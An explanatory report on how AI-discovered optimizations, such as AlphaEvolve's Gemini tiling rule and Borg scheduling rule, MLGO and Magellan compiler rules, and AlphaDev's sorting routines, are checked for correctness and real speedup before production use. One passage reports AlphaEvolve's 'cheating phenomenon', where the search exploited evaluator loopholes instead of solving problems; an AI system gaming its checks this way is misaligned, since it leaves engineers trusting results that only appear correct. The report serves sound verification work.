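# Verification of AI-discovered optimizations before their use in production AI systems

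## What AI-discovered optimizations are and what has to be checked

An AI-discovered optimization is a change to code, hardware or a model's design that an automated search or an AI model proposed in order to improve speed, cost or quality. Companies now use such changes in the systems that train AI models and run them for users. One example is used to train Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Training a model like Gemini consists largely of multiplying very large matrices (grids of numbers). The chips have only a little fast memory, so the software splits each multiplication into blocks that fit, which engineers call tiling. The best block sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip, and finding them by hand is slow. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, produced a rule for choosing them. Novikov, Vũ and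 colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the rule sped up the multiplication program by 23% on average compared with the rule Google's experts had designed, cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and runs in production.

Before switching the rule on, Google's engineers had to know that it was faster and that the matrix products were still correct. Wrong products might not cause a crash. A training run fed slightly wrong numbers could continue for weeks and end in a worse model, and it would be hard to trace the fault back to a choice of block size. The engineers also needed some assurance that the speedup held for the matrices Gemini actually uses, on the chips it trains on. Such decisions are becoming routine. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool in designing its next chips.

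An accelerator is a chip built to do neural network arithmetic quickly. The common kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), sold by companies such as NVIDIA and AMD, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip and optimizes it in the process, so an AI-written kernel often has to outperform code that a good compiler has already optimized. The production stack is the software and hardware an organisation relies on for real training runs and real users, so it doesn't include a kernel that has only been used in benchmarks. A reference implementation is the trusted existing version that engineers compare a new one against.

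### How the search works

Most of these optimizations come from the same kind of loop. A generator proposes candidates, and a program called the evaluator runs and scores them. The generator then uses the best candidates to produce the next round. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the scores stop improving.

AlphaEvolve's generator is a pair of language models, a fast one that produces many candidates and a stronger one that occasionally produces better ideas. An engineer marks the parts of an existing program that may change and supplies the evaluator, a function that takes a program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. In each round, the system draws a parent program and some other past attempts from a database and puts them in a prompt, usually with their scores. A language model responds with edits, each consisting of a stretch of old code and its replacement.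 The system applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its scores. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

The other systems fill the two roles differently. AlphaDev, which Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, used to find short sorting routines, builds a program one processor instruction at a time and learns from a reward for correct outputs and low running time. AlphaChip, the method of Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, places the components of a chip one by one and receives its reward when the layout is complete. At Meta, the system in *KernelEvolve* (2025) has language models write kernels and scores each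 by

speedup = (running time of the reference) / (running time of the new kernel),

where the reference is compiled code from PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. A score of 2 means twice as fast. A kernel whose results fail the accuracy check gets zero, however fast it is. This is a sensible way to combine speed with correctness, though it protects only against the errors that the accuracy check can detect.

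Evaluating a candidate can take a lot of compute, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use on the order of 100 compute-hours on a single one. To avoid using that much on faulty programs, AlphaEvolve lets the user arrange tests in an evaluation cascade. New candidates first run at small scale, which filters out the plainly faulty ones. The rest are tested on increasingly difficult sets of test cases, and a candidate moves to the next set only if it has done well enough on all the earlier ones. For a kernel, the cascade might start with a single small matrix, continue with a range of shapes, and end with long timing runs for the few remaining candidates.

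The cascade saves computing time, but it can discard a candidate that does poorly in early stages and would have done well later. It also makes the surviving candidates look more thoroughly examined than they are, because even the hardest stage is part of the search, and its results influence what the generator tries next.

### Why a winning score is weak evidence

Suppose a search tries 1,000 tiling rules, each exactly as fast as the old one, and each timing has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of the thousand will look about 3.2% faster because the search selects the rule with the luckiest error. If we time that rule again, its expected gain is zero. The illusory gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 4.9% for a million. In real searches, candidates descend from one another and some really are better, but the bias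 is in the same direction.

Luck can also enter through the choice of test cases. A tiling rule may suit the particular matrix shapes in the evaluator and do poorly on others. The usual remedy is a held-out set of test cases, which the search never sees and engineers use only to judge its final result. For the Gemini rule, Google collected shapes from the kernel's real users, ran the search on half of them and kept the other half for testing. Mankowitz and colleagues timed AlphaDev's programs on ten machines during training, then took new measurements of the finished routines on a hundred machines.

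New measurements help less when the evaluator itself is flawed. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was that the evaluator tested some conditions only in places when they should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks only a finite list of points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search keeps whatever scores well, and among thousands of programs some will score well without solving the problem.

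The same can happen with kernels. If the search never tests a matrix containing very large values, a second batch of ordinary matrices won't expose a kernel that fails on such values. A held-out set drawn in the same way as the search's own tests helps catch optimizations that passed by luck, but it is unlikely to catch those that exploit a gap in the tests. To catch those, somebody has to run a different kind of test, prove something about the code, or read it.

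Reading the code can substantially change which optimizations ship. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe an 11-hour unattended run on Google's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Although the toolkit has nearly 17,000 unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code), the engineers rejected four of the optimizations in review and shipped two.

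### Three questions

The decision to adopt a change comes down to three questions.

1. Does the new version give acceptable results?
2. Is it better where it will run?
3. Does that hold after deployment?

A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. Google has reported on all three for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for ranking the machines that could take a given job. Borg had already established that each machine on the list was available and able to run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". This answers the first question almost without testing but leaves the second open. To answer the second, Google ran the rule in a simulator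 on past workloads, and then on recent ones that had not been used in the search. After switching the rule on across the whole fleet, Google measured again and found that it recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

The account of the Gemini rule gives less detail on the third question. The argument about results again rests on design, because the rule picks block sizes without changing the mathematical operation. The timings come from real TPUs, but Novikov and colleagues do not explain whether the 1% saving in training time was measured in live training runs or calculated from the kernel's speed.

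An optimization also has to be checked where it will run. A kernel can be much faster in isolation and barely change the total time, as when a 23% kernel speedup reduced the total by only 1%. It can also be faster on one generation of chips and slower on the next. It also matters who can do the checking. Anyone can test AlphaDev's sorting routines because they are in a public library, but outsiders have to rely on Google's account of the Gemini rule.

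### What "same output" means

For most arithmetic on accelerators, requiring the old and new versions to produce identical outputs on the same inputs is the wrong test for the first question.

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the number's scale. Each operation rounds its result to fit, so the order of additions can change the total even when the machine rounds every step correctly. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for 1,000 + 4 + 4, whose exact sum is 1,008. Working from the left, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

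Real machines keep more digits but behave the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay published by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The essay also takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

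Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a kernel splits the work among many parts of the chip. Changing the block sizes can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers, so a tiling rule can alter the last digits of the answer even when the mathematics is unchanged. Results can also differ because, as *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out, some hardware computes a × b + c in one step and rounds once, while other code rounds after multiplying and again after adding. Chips also treat numbers very close to zero differently, with some keeping them and others replacing them with zero. NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its neural-network library, states that no routine guarantees identical bits across chip architectures (cited in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, 2026).

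Accelerators can reproduce a result exactly. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU with the same data and got identical bits every time. Results tend to differ when the code, the chip or the grouping of the inputs changes, and an optimization usually changes at least one of these.

One could still require bit-identical results. Donaghy and colleagues did so for the training of a whole language model by forcing every chip to add in one fixed order, which made training slower. This requirement is awkward for someone looking for a faster kernel, because reordering the additions is often what makes a kernel faster. Engineers therefore usually set a tolerance, the numerical difference from the reference that a test accepts as rounding error. The tolerance has to be wide enough to accept real rounding error, so the test may also accept a small bug.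 Rounding error itself is not always harmless, since deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to these differences, according to *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024).

Other kinds of change need other standards. A sorting routine only rearranges numbers, so its output can and should match the old routine's exactly, as should the output of a circuit that must produce the same bits as before. Engineers judge a chip layout by measures such as wire length, power and area, because it has no output to compare in this way. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the wire lengths of AlphaChip's placements with those of placements by Google's own chip designers. Neural architecture search, which automatically searches for a neural network's structure, produces a network that computes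 something different from the old one, so engineers have to train it and measure how well it does.

The table lists the main cases with published deployment claims and one case without such a claim. The checks listed are those the developers reported.

| What changed | Published | Checks reported | Does the source say it was deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for splitting matrix multiplications in Gemini training (AlphaEvolve) | May 2025 | Operation unchanged by design; timing on real TPUs; held-out matrix shapes | Yes: Novikov and colleagues |
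| Rule for ranking machines in Borg (AlphaEvolve) | May 2025 | Valid by design; simulation, including unseen workloads; measurement after deployment | Yes, across the whole fleet: Novikov and colleagues |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU (AlphaEvolve) | May 2025 | TPU designers validated that it still works correctly | Integrated into a TPU then in preparation: Google DeepMind |
| Compiler-generated code for attention, a core operation of language models, on GPUs (AlphaEvolve) | May 2025 | Comparison with the reference on random inputs; experts confirmed the final version for all inputs | No deployment stated: Novikov and colleagues |
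| Short sorting routines in the C++ library of LLVM, an open-source compiler project (AlphaDev) | June 2023 | Tests on input sequences, covering every ordering for three elements; timing on 100 machines; code review | Yes: Mankowitz and colleagues |
| Layouts of TPU blocks (AlphaChip) | 2021 (method), 2024 (use in later TPUs) | Power, performance and area against human designs; wire length against the TPU design team's placements | Yes, in three TPU generations: Google DeepMind |
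| Kernels for Meta's recommendation models (KernelEvolve) | December 2025 | Numerical comparison with PyTorch; timing against compiled PyTorch code | Yes: *KernelEvolve* |

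## Searches that can change speed but not the operation: the Gemini tiling heuristic

One way to make an AI-written rule safe is to let it choose only among options that all give a valid result. A bad choice then wastes time or memory but does not corrupt the result. Google relied on this design for the Gemini tiling rule, and its compiler engineers had already used it for years. This protection depends on every option being valid.

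### How tiling works

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, A and B, gives a third matrix, C. Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B. If the row is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the column is (5, 6, 7, 8), the entry is 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70.

A and B are stored in the chip's large main memory, and the chip must copy numbers into its small fast memory before multiplying them. Suppose it computes one entry of C at a time and keeps nothing afterwards. Each of the 16 entries requires four numbers from A and four from B, which makes 128 loads. A and B contain only 32 numbers in total, so the chip fetches each number four times.

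Now split each matrix into four 2 × 2 tiles. To compute the top-left tile of C, the chip does the following:

1. It loads the top-left tiles of A and B, multiplies them, and keeps the 2 × 2 result in fast memory.
2. It loads the top-right tile of A and the bottom-left tile of B, multiplies them, and adds the result to what it has.
3. It writes the finished tile to main memory.

For the entry above, step 1 gives 5 + 12 = 17 and step 2 adds 21 + 32 = 53, for the same total of 70. The chip loads 16 numbers to compute four entries, so the whole product takes 64 loads instead of 128. Fast memory has to hold three tiles at a time, or 12 numbers.

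Tiles don't have to be square. A tiling rule picks three sizes: M, the number of rows of A in a tile; P, the number of columns of B; and N, the length of the stretch that the chip multiplies and adds up in one step. For the 4 × 4 example, some of the options are:

| M, N, P | Numbers held in fast memory | Numbers loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 128 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 64 |
| 4, 1, 4 | 24 | 32 |
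| 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 32 |

The last two options load the same amount, but one needs half as much fast memory. It also takes four small steps where the other takes one large step, and small steps may use the chip's multiplication unit inefficiently. So even here, counting loads isn't enough to determine which option is fastest.

Tile size matters more on a real chip because arithmetic is much faster than loading data. JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a guide to the numerical library on which Google built Gemini, puts the balance point for one TPU model, the v5e, at about 240 arithmetic operations per byte loaded. With square tiles of side t and two-byte numbers, each loaded byte supports t/2 operations, so the tiles must be about 480 numbers wide for loading to keep up with the multiplication unit.

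If the chip keeps its running totals in four-byte form, tiles of side 512 take up 2 MiB and tiles of side 2,048 take up 32 MiB. According to jeffcarp's *A Debugging Journey into XLA, TPUs, and JAX*, the older TPU v3 has 16 MiB of fast memory per core and the v5e has 128 MiB. The larger tiles would therefore fit only on the v5e. Even there, they may have less room, because engineers sometimes use the same memory to load a model's weights ahead of time, as JAX's *How to Think About TPUs* explains.

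Large tiles can also fit the matrix badly. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide* gives an example of a matrix that does not divide evenly into 128 × 128 tiles. The chip has to process six tiles, and most of the work on two of them is wasted.

Before AlphaEvolve, engineers chose block sizes either by measuring performance or by following a rule. MaxText's *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, a guide to writing TPU kernels, recommends running the kernel with many block sizes and keeping the one that performs best. This is hard to beat for a single input shape, but Novikov and colleagues point out that it interrupts researchers' work, because they have to tune again whenever a shape changes. Alternatively, an expert could write a rule for choosing reasonable sizes for any shape. The expert has to understand the kernel, the chip, the compiler and any other operations that run alongside,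 and writing a good rule can take months.

### What AlphaEvolve could change

AlphaEvolve took over the expert's job by searching over the code of the rule, which takes the shapes of the matrices and returns tile sizes. It could not change the mathematical operation that the kernel carries out. A language model that rewrites a whole kernel can drop a term from a sum or skip a step because the result looks faster, but such changes were not possible in this search.

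The score was the kernel's running time on real TPUs. Keeping half of the users' shapes out of the search is especially important for a tiling rule, because a program could get an excellent score by listing the best tile sizes for every shape in the search and still be useless for other shapes. Testing on the held-out shapes would reveal this.

The input shapes used to search for the heuristic and those used to test it came from the same pool of users, so the test gives little evidence of how well the heuristic would work for a future model with different layer sizes or a new TPU with a different amount of fast memory. Google could repeat the search in either case, since Novikov and colleagues report that it took days.

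The paper reports an average speedup of 23% "across all kernels", but it does not give the number of shapes, the spread of the results, or a separate average for the held-out half. The average would also be 23% if nine shapes ran 30% faster and one ran 40% slower. Whether that was acceptable would depend on how often Gemini used the slower shape.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the infrastructure results impressive but wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that there was not enough information to evaluate them in depth. Outsiders can run similar searches on their own kernels. Davis mentions OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation that was already available in June 2025. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud that December, and it became generally available in July 2026. To check the Gemini result,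 however, outsiders would need Google's kernel and its list of shapes.

### What the 23% and the 1% imply

The two published figures can at least be checked against each other. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls to 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of what it was. That saves 18.7% of the kernel's time. For this to reduce total training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for

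0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

of training time before the change.

Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the team had optimized the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%, which could also mean that the time itself fell by that much. The kernel's share would then be 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3%.

The rounding of the 1% matters more than the choice between these readings. A true saving anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5% rounds to 1%, and on the first reading that puts the kernel's share anywhere from 2.7% to 8%. Any share in that range is plausible for one important kernel among many, so the figures are consistent, but the check is too loose to catch a modest exaggeration. Novikov and colleagues also compare the days of automated search with different amounts of engineering time, several months in the white paper and weeks in the announcement.

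Because the kernel takes about 5% of training time, further tuning could shorten training by at most about 5%. Still, saving 1% of a hundred-day training run would free all of its chips for a day.

### Where "correct by construction" can fail

Novikov and colleagues say that the kernel's correctness is "maintained by construction" because the search changes the tiling but not the mathematical operation. Correctness follows only if the kernel computes the right product for every tile size the rule might return. A bug-free kernel using exact arithmetic meets this condition, but real kernels can fail to meet it in two ways.

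A new tile size can change the rounding because it can change the order of the additions. In the worked example, the chip added 17 and 53 with N = 2, but with N = 1 it would have added 5, 12, 21 and 32 one after another. In a simple kernel, only N has this effect, since M and P determine which entries the chip computes together, not how it adds up each one.

 

The other is a bug that no earlier tile size had triggered. This could happen in Pallas, the JAX extension in which Google's engineers write custom kernels. Suppose a rule picks N = 3 for the 4 × 4 example. The first step covers positions 1 to 3 and gives 5 + 12 + 21 = 38. The second covers position 4, which adds 32, and two positions that don't exist. JAX's *Grids and BlockSpecs* warns that the values there are unspecified and that programmers should assume they are garbage. Unless the kernel sets them to zero, their products end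 up in every entry of C. Overshooting along M or P doesn't corrupt C, because the garbage affects only rows or columns outside it, which Pallas discards.

If the experts' old rule always picked an N that divided the matrix evenly, a kernel without the zeroing step could have worked for years. A new rule that picked N = 3 would trigger the fault, and a search that scored only running time wouldn't detect it, because multiplying garbage values takes no longer than multiplying real data.

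Engineers can close this gap in the kernel itself. In JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a tutorial for a recent generation of NVIDIA GPUs, the example kernel stops with an error unless all three tile sizes divide the matrix dimensions exactly. Pallas also has a test mode that currently fills the missing positions with "not a number", a value that turns any sum containing it into "not a number" too, so the mistake is easy to see.

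Novikov and colleagues do not say whether the Gemini kernel has such a guard, and they report no comparison of its outputs under the old and new rules. They do report output tests and expert confirmation for AlphaEvolve's change to FlashAttention, an attention kernel, where the search could edit the computation itself. Google may well have run its ordinary kernel tests on the tiling rule without mentioning them. A direct comparison would have needed little extra computation, because the search was already running the kernel on every shape to time it.

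The Borg scheduling rule has a firmer version of the same protection, since Borg removes unsuitable machines before the rule ranks the rest.

### Learned rules inside a compiler

Compilers make many choices of this kind, and Google was using machine learning for some of them well before AlphaEvolve. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework for doing this in LLVM. Its first application was inlining, in which the compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program larger, because the code now appears in several places, or smaller, because the compiler can often simplify the copy and sometimes delete the original. Finding the best combination of inlining decisions is intractable for large programs, so compilers use rules of thumb.

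MLGO replaces the rule of thumb for inlining with a small neural network. When the compiler reaches a call, existing code first checks whether inlining is allowed. If it is, the compiler gives the network 11 numbers, such as the sizes of the two functions and how many places call them, and the network returns a yes or no. If the answer is yes, existing code does the inlining. Trofin and colleagues summarize the principle as "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". In *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*, Trofin similarly advises engineers to use machine learning to decide "among correctness-preserving alternatives".

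As well as correct output, engineers expect a compiler to produce identical output whenever they give it identical input, so Google trains the network beforehand and builds a fixed copy into the compiler. A compiler also has to finish in reasonable time. A network that inlined too many function calls could produce a program that was correct but so large that later stages of compilation became very slow. Trofin and colleagues therefore set a hard limit on how much the code may grow.

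Before relying on the network, they tested it on software it had not trained on: three other internal applications, the Clang compiler and a standard benchmark suite. They also tested it four months later, after the applications and LLVM had changed, and it still beat the old rule, though by somewhat less. The compiler containing the network went through the same release process as any other version.

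Google then deployed it. Qian and Trofin (2022), in *MLGO*, report that it reduced code size by 3% to 7% across various software. A second network, for register allocation, let large data-centre applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second, and the gain lasted for months after deployment. Registers are the few storage slots inside a processor, and the network selects which value to move out when they are full. A poor choice adds trips to memory but does not change the program's result.

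That holds only if the rest of the compiler handles every permitted choice properly. A slide on register allocation in *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM* (Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, 2022) mentions that training on the Chromium browser's code exposed several new bugs in the compiler or linker, but gives no details. One plausible explanation is that a network in training makes choices no human-written rule would make, much like the untested tile size, and so runs parts of the compiler that had seen little use.

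Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) combined the two lines of work in *Magellan*, using AlphaEvolve to write LLVM's inlining rule as ordinary C++ code instead of a neural network. LLVM still checks whether inlining is legal before it runs the rule, and *Magellan* concludes that the compiler's output is "always correct" for any rule that integrates successfully.

This claim assumes slightly more for Magellan than for MLGO. MLGO's neural network can only return a number. In Magellan's more flexible setting, the rule is a program that receives the function call itself and can use LLVM's tools to explore the surrounding code. Some of those tools can also modify code, so the guarantee assumes that the rule only reads it. A reviewer can check this because the finished rule for reducing size has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the rule that engineers wrote by hand.

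There is good evidence that this rule is useful. File size is easy to measure and doesn't vary between runs, which avoids most of the random variation that affects timing. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on four monthly snapshots of the application used in the search, and it made the program 5.75% to 5.95% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. On more than ten production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, slightly better than the 8.52% achieved by the neural network already in use.

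The evidence for their speed rule is weaker. Two searches started from a rule that never inlined anything, and neither beat LLVM. A third, which started from the best rule of an earlier search, produced a compiler that ran 0.61% faster. They timed Clang, the same program they had used to score candidates, and they report no test of the speed rule on other programs. Some of that 0.61% could be luck, because they tried 40 settings in each round and the timings were noisy.

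Chen and colleagues do not report that either rule has entered production. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had provided insights for compiler strategies that reduced software's storage footprint by nearly 9%. This is close to Magellan's 8.79%, but they didn't name the project or describe any checks.

Magellan also includes a task where the legality check can't come first. Engineers training a model across many TPUs have to decide how to divide each operation among the chips. A rule can pick a permitted option for every operation and still produce a plan that needs more memory than the chips have, so the check has to cover the finished plan. Chen and colleagues searched for a rule using five public problems from a competition and evaluated the result on 20 private ones, where it performed about as well as the top entries. Integration into Google's compiler was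 still in progress.

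## Testing every possible input: AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaEvolve's rule for Gemini could only choose block sizes, whereas AlphaDev wrote its sorting routines from scratch. One wrong instruction could ruin the whole program, so protection against errors had to come from testing. Tests normally leave most inputs untried, but thirteen tests can cover every case for a routine that sorts three numbers.

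These short routines matter because they can run many times when a library sorts one long list. The library's sorting function splits the list into smaller and smaller pieces, then uses routines for three, four or five items to sort the smallest.

### Building a program one instruction at a time

AlphaDev works in assembly, the readable form of a processor's own instructions. For sorting a fixed number of items it mainly needs three kinds:

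- A move copies a number from one place to another.
- A compare records whether one number is less than, equal to or greater than another.
- A conditional move copies a number only if the last comparison came out a certain way.

These programs contain no jumps, so the processor runs the same instructions in the same order whatever the input.

Mankowitz and colleagues set up the search as a single-player game. The program starts empty, and each turn adds one instruction to the end. Some moves are illegal, such as using a register before the program has stored anything in it. After each turn, the system runs the program so far on a fixed set of test sequences and compares the results with the correctly sorted ones. The reward depends on both correctness and speed, with speed measured by either the number of instructions or the actual running time. AlphaDev chooses its moves as AlphaZero, DeepMind's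 system for playing chess and Go, does. A neural network suggests promising instructions and estimates the final reward, and a tree search uses these estimates to look ahead.

Leaving some input orderings out of the test set would be risky. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) used a constraint solver to look for a program that sorts four items, and tested candidates on only some of the possible orderings. The solver produced its first program in 23 minutes, but every program it produced before the time limit was wrong.

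### Why thirteen tests are enough

AlphaDev's sorting programs are built from moves, compares and conditional moves, which do no arithmetic, and never compare an item with a fixed number. They therefore treat (10, 20, 30) exactly as they treat (1, 2, 3). Their behavior depends only on the relative order of the items, including ties, and three items have 13 possible relative orders.

| Relative order | Test sequences | Number |
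|---|---|---|
| All different | (1,2,3), (1,3,2), (2,1,3), (2,3,1), (3,1,2), (3,2,1) | 6 |
| The two smallest equal | (1,1,2), (1,2,1), (2,1,1) | 3 |
| The two largest equal | (1,2,2), (2,1,2), (2,2,1) | 3 |
| All equal | (1,1,1) | 1 |

A program that gives the right output for all 13 will sort any three numbers.

It is tempting to skip the ties, since the order of equal items doesn't matter. Ullrich and Hack did skip them, arguing that a program of this kind that sorts every sequence of different numbers also sorts the rest. That isn't true in general. Consider a five-instruction program for two items, x and y:

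1. Compare x and y.
2. If x is smaller, copy x to a spare register.
3. If x is larger, copy y to the spare register.
4. If x is larger, copy x over y.
5. Copy the spare register over x.

This sorts (1, 2) and (2, 1) correctly. On (5, 5), neither step 2 nor step 3 copies anything, so step 5 overwrites the first 5 with whatever was in the spare register. Testing ties for three items as well would have added only seven sequences.

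### The swap move

The supplement to the AlphaDev paper includes a 17-instruction program for three items, one instruction shorter than the best human version. Call the items A, B and C. Apart from reading and writing memory, the program does three things:

1. It puts B and C in order, so that from here on B ≤ C.
2. It compares A with C. The larger goes last, and the smaller, min(A, C), becomes the provisional middle item.
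3. It compares A with B. If A is larger, B goes first and the provisional middle item stays. Otherwise A goes first and B becomes the middle item.

Given (9, 5, 2), the first step sets B = 2 and C = 5. The second puts 9 last and makes 5 the provisional middle item. Because 9 is larger than 2, the third puts 2 first, which gives (2, 5, 9).

In the third step, the human version compares B with the provisional middle item instead of with A. It therefore computes the smallest item as min(A, B, C), while AlphaDev's program computes only min(A, B). The human version needs an extra instruction to copy the provisional middle item before overwriting it. AlphaDev's program doesn't need that instruction because a register still holds A.

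Mankowitz and colleagues call this shortcut the swap move. It is valid only because the first step ensures that C is at least as large as B. A differs from the provisional middle item only when A is larger than C, and B then goes first whichever of the two the program compares it with.

Without the first step, the shortcut can fail. Given (3, 2, 1), AlphaDev's last two steps alone return (2, 1, 3), while the human version's last two steps return (1, 2, 3). An engineer who copied the shorter ending into another sorting program would have to make sure that B ≤ C there too. AlphaDev also found a "copy move" that saves an instruction when sorting eight items. This move relies on earlier steps to ensure that D ≥ min(A, C).

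### Fewer tests for longer sequences

The number of relative orders grows quickly with the number of items. If N items have k distinct values, the number of possible orders is the number of ways to divide the items into k groups of equal items, multiplied by the k! ways to rank the groups. The total is the sum of these products for k from 1 to N. For three items, it is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 13.

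| Items | Relative orders, with ties | Sequences of 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 545,835 | 256 |

A finished program that sorts eight items could process all 545,835 test sequences in well under a second. But AlphaDev repeats the test throughout a search that can cover millions of programs. Even with six items, testing slowed training considerably.

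The last column of the table comes from the zero-one principle, a classic shortcut for testing sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparators, which are steps that take two numbers and put the smaller first. The principle is that a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers. If a network put 7 before 4 in some output, we could replace every input of 7 or more with 1 and every other input with 0. Each comparator would order its two inputs as before unless they had become equal, in which case their order wouldn't matter. The network would therefore put a 1 before a 0, which can't happen if it sorts every binary sequence.

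AlphaDev treats the compare and the conditional move as separate instructions, so its programs don't have to consist of whole comparators. A conditional move can copy a number that wasn't compared, and the zero-one principle can then fail. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 binary sequences of length four but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1). It returns (2, 2, 3, 4), losing the 1 and writing the 2 twice. That output is in ascending order, so a test that checked only the order would miss the error.

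To recover the shortcut, they proved what they call the Assembly Zero-One Principle, which adds a condition on conditional moves. Suppose that the program compares u with v and then copies p over q only if u < v. The condition is:

if u < v, then p and q must both lie between u and v (or equal one of them).

Similar conditions cover the other kinds of conditional move.

The proof compares two procedures. One runs the program and then replaces the numbers with 0s and 1s using some cutoff, and the other replaces the numbers first. If the two always give the same result, the argument about 7 and 4 works again. A plain move gives the same result in either order, and a compare doesn't change any numbers. With a conditional move, replacing the numbers first could turn u < v into a tie, and the program would then skip a copy it would otherwise make. This happens only when the cutoff doesn't separate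 u and v, so every number between them becomes the same bit. Since p and q are among those numbers, skipping the copy makes no difference.

Checking this condition directly would require running the program on all the sequences that the principle is meant to avoid testing. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore proved that a check on binary sequences is enough. Whenever a comparison finds two equal bits, any conditional move before the next comparison must have that same value in both the bit it would copy and the bit it would overwrite. AlphaDev can rule out instructions that break this rule as it builds a program. This may exclude some shorter programs, but it made searches for up to eight items feasible. AlphaDev saved three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

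The 17-instruction program for three items also meets the condition. In its first two steps, the conditional moves involve only the two numbers just compared, so a tie doesn't affect the result. In the third step, the program compares A with B but may copy B over the provisional middle item, min(A, C). If A = B, the copy changes nothing, because B ≤ C means that min(A, C) also equals B. The guarantee that B ≤ C therefore makes both the swap move and the binary test valid.

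Eight binary sequences are therefore enough to prove the program correct. They cover exactly the seven relative orders with ties, since (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) have the same order. Ullrich and Hack tested the other six orders, which have no ties. A theorem guarantees that a program that passes the binary test also sorts the untested cases correctly. The five-instruction example shows that no such theorem can hold for tests without ties.

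### Later checks and improvements

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof, which took more than three days to run, that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents two shorter programs. The first has 14 instructions and repeats some of them in a loop. The second has 15 instructions and no jumps, and it uses the results of the comparisons to look up each item's final position in a table.

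Ullrich and Hack attribute the conflict to the choice of instructions. If a program may use only moves, compares and conditional moves, AlphaDev's length is the shortest possible. For three items, they count 11 instructions because they leave out the three that read the items from memory and the three that write them back. They found all 5,602 programs of that length. For four items, they spent two weeks ruling out every program of 19 instructions, so the minimum is 20. Adding the eight reads and writes gives 28, which is AlphaDev's length. Leaving ties out of the tests doesn't undermine these minimums, because no shorter program can sort even distinct numbers, and programs of both minimum lengths exist that sort every input correctly. Any of the 5,602 programs would still need testing on ties before use.

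A seemingly complete test can also miss a fault in how a program compares numbers. Neri's 15-instruction program sorts all 13 sequences in the earlier table correctly, but it relies on a processor flag for unsigned comparisons, so it treats a negative number as a very large positive one. Given (1, −1, 5), the program as printed returns (1, 5, −1), even though Neri declared it for ordinary signed integers. Thirteen tests are enough only if the program compares numbers as intended. Running the same 13 patterns with −1, 0 and 1 would expose the fault.

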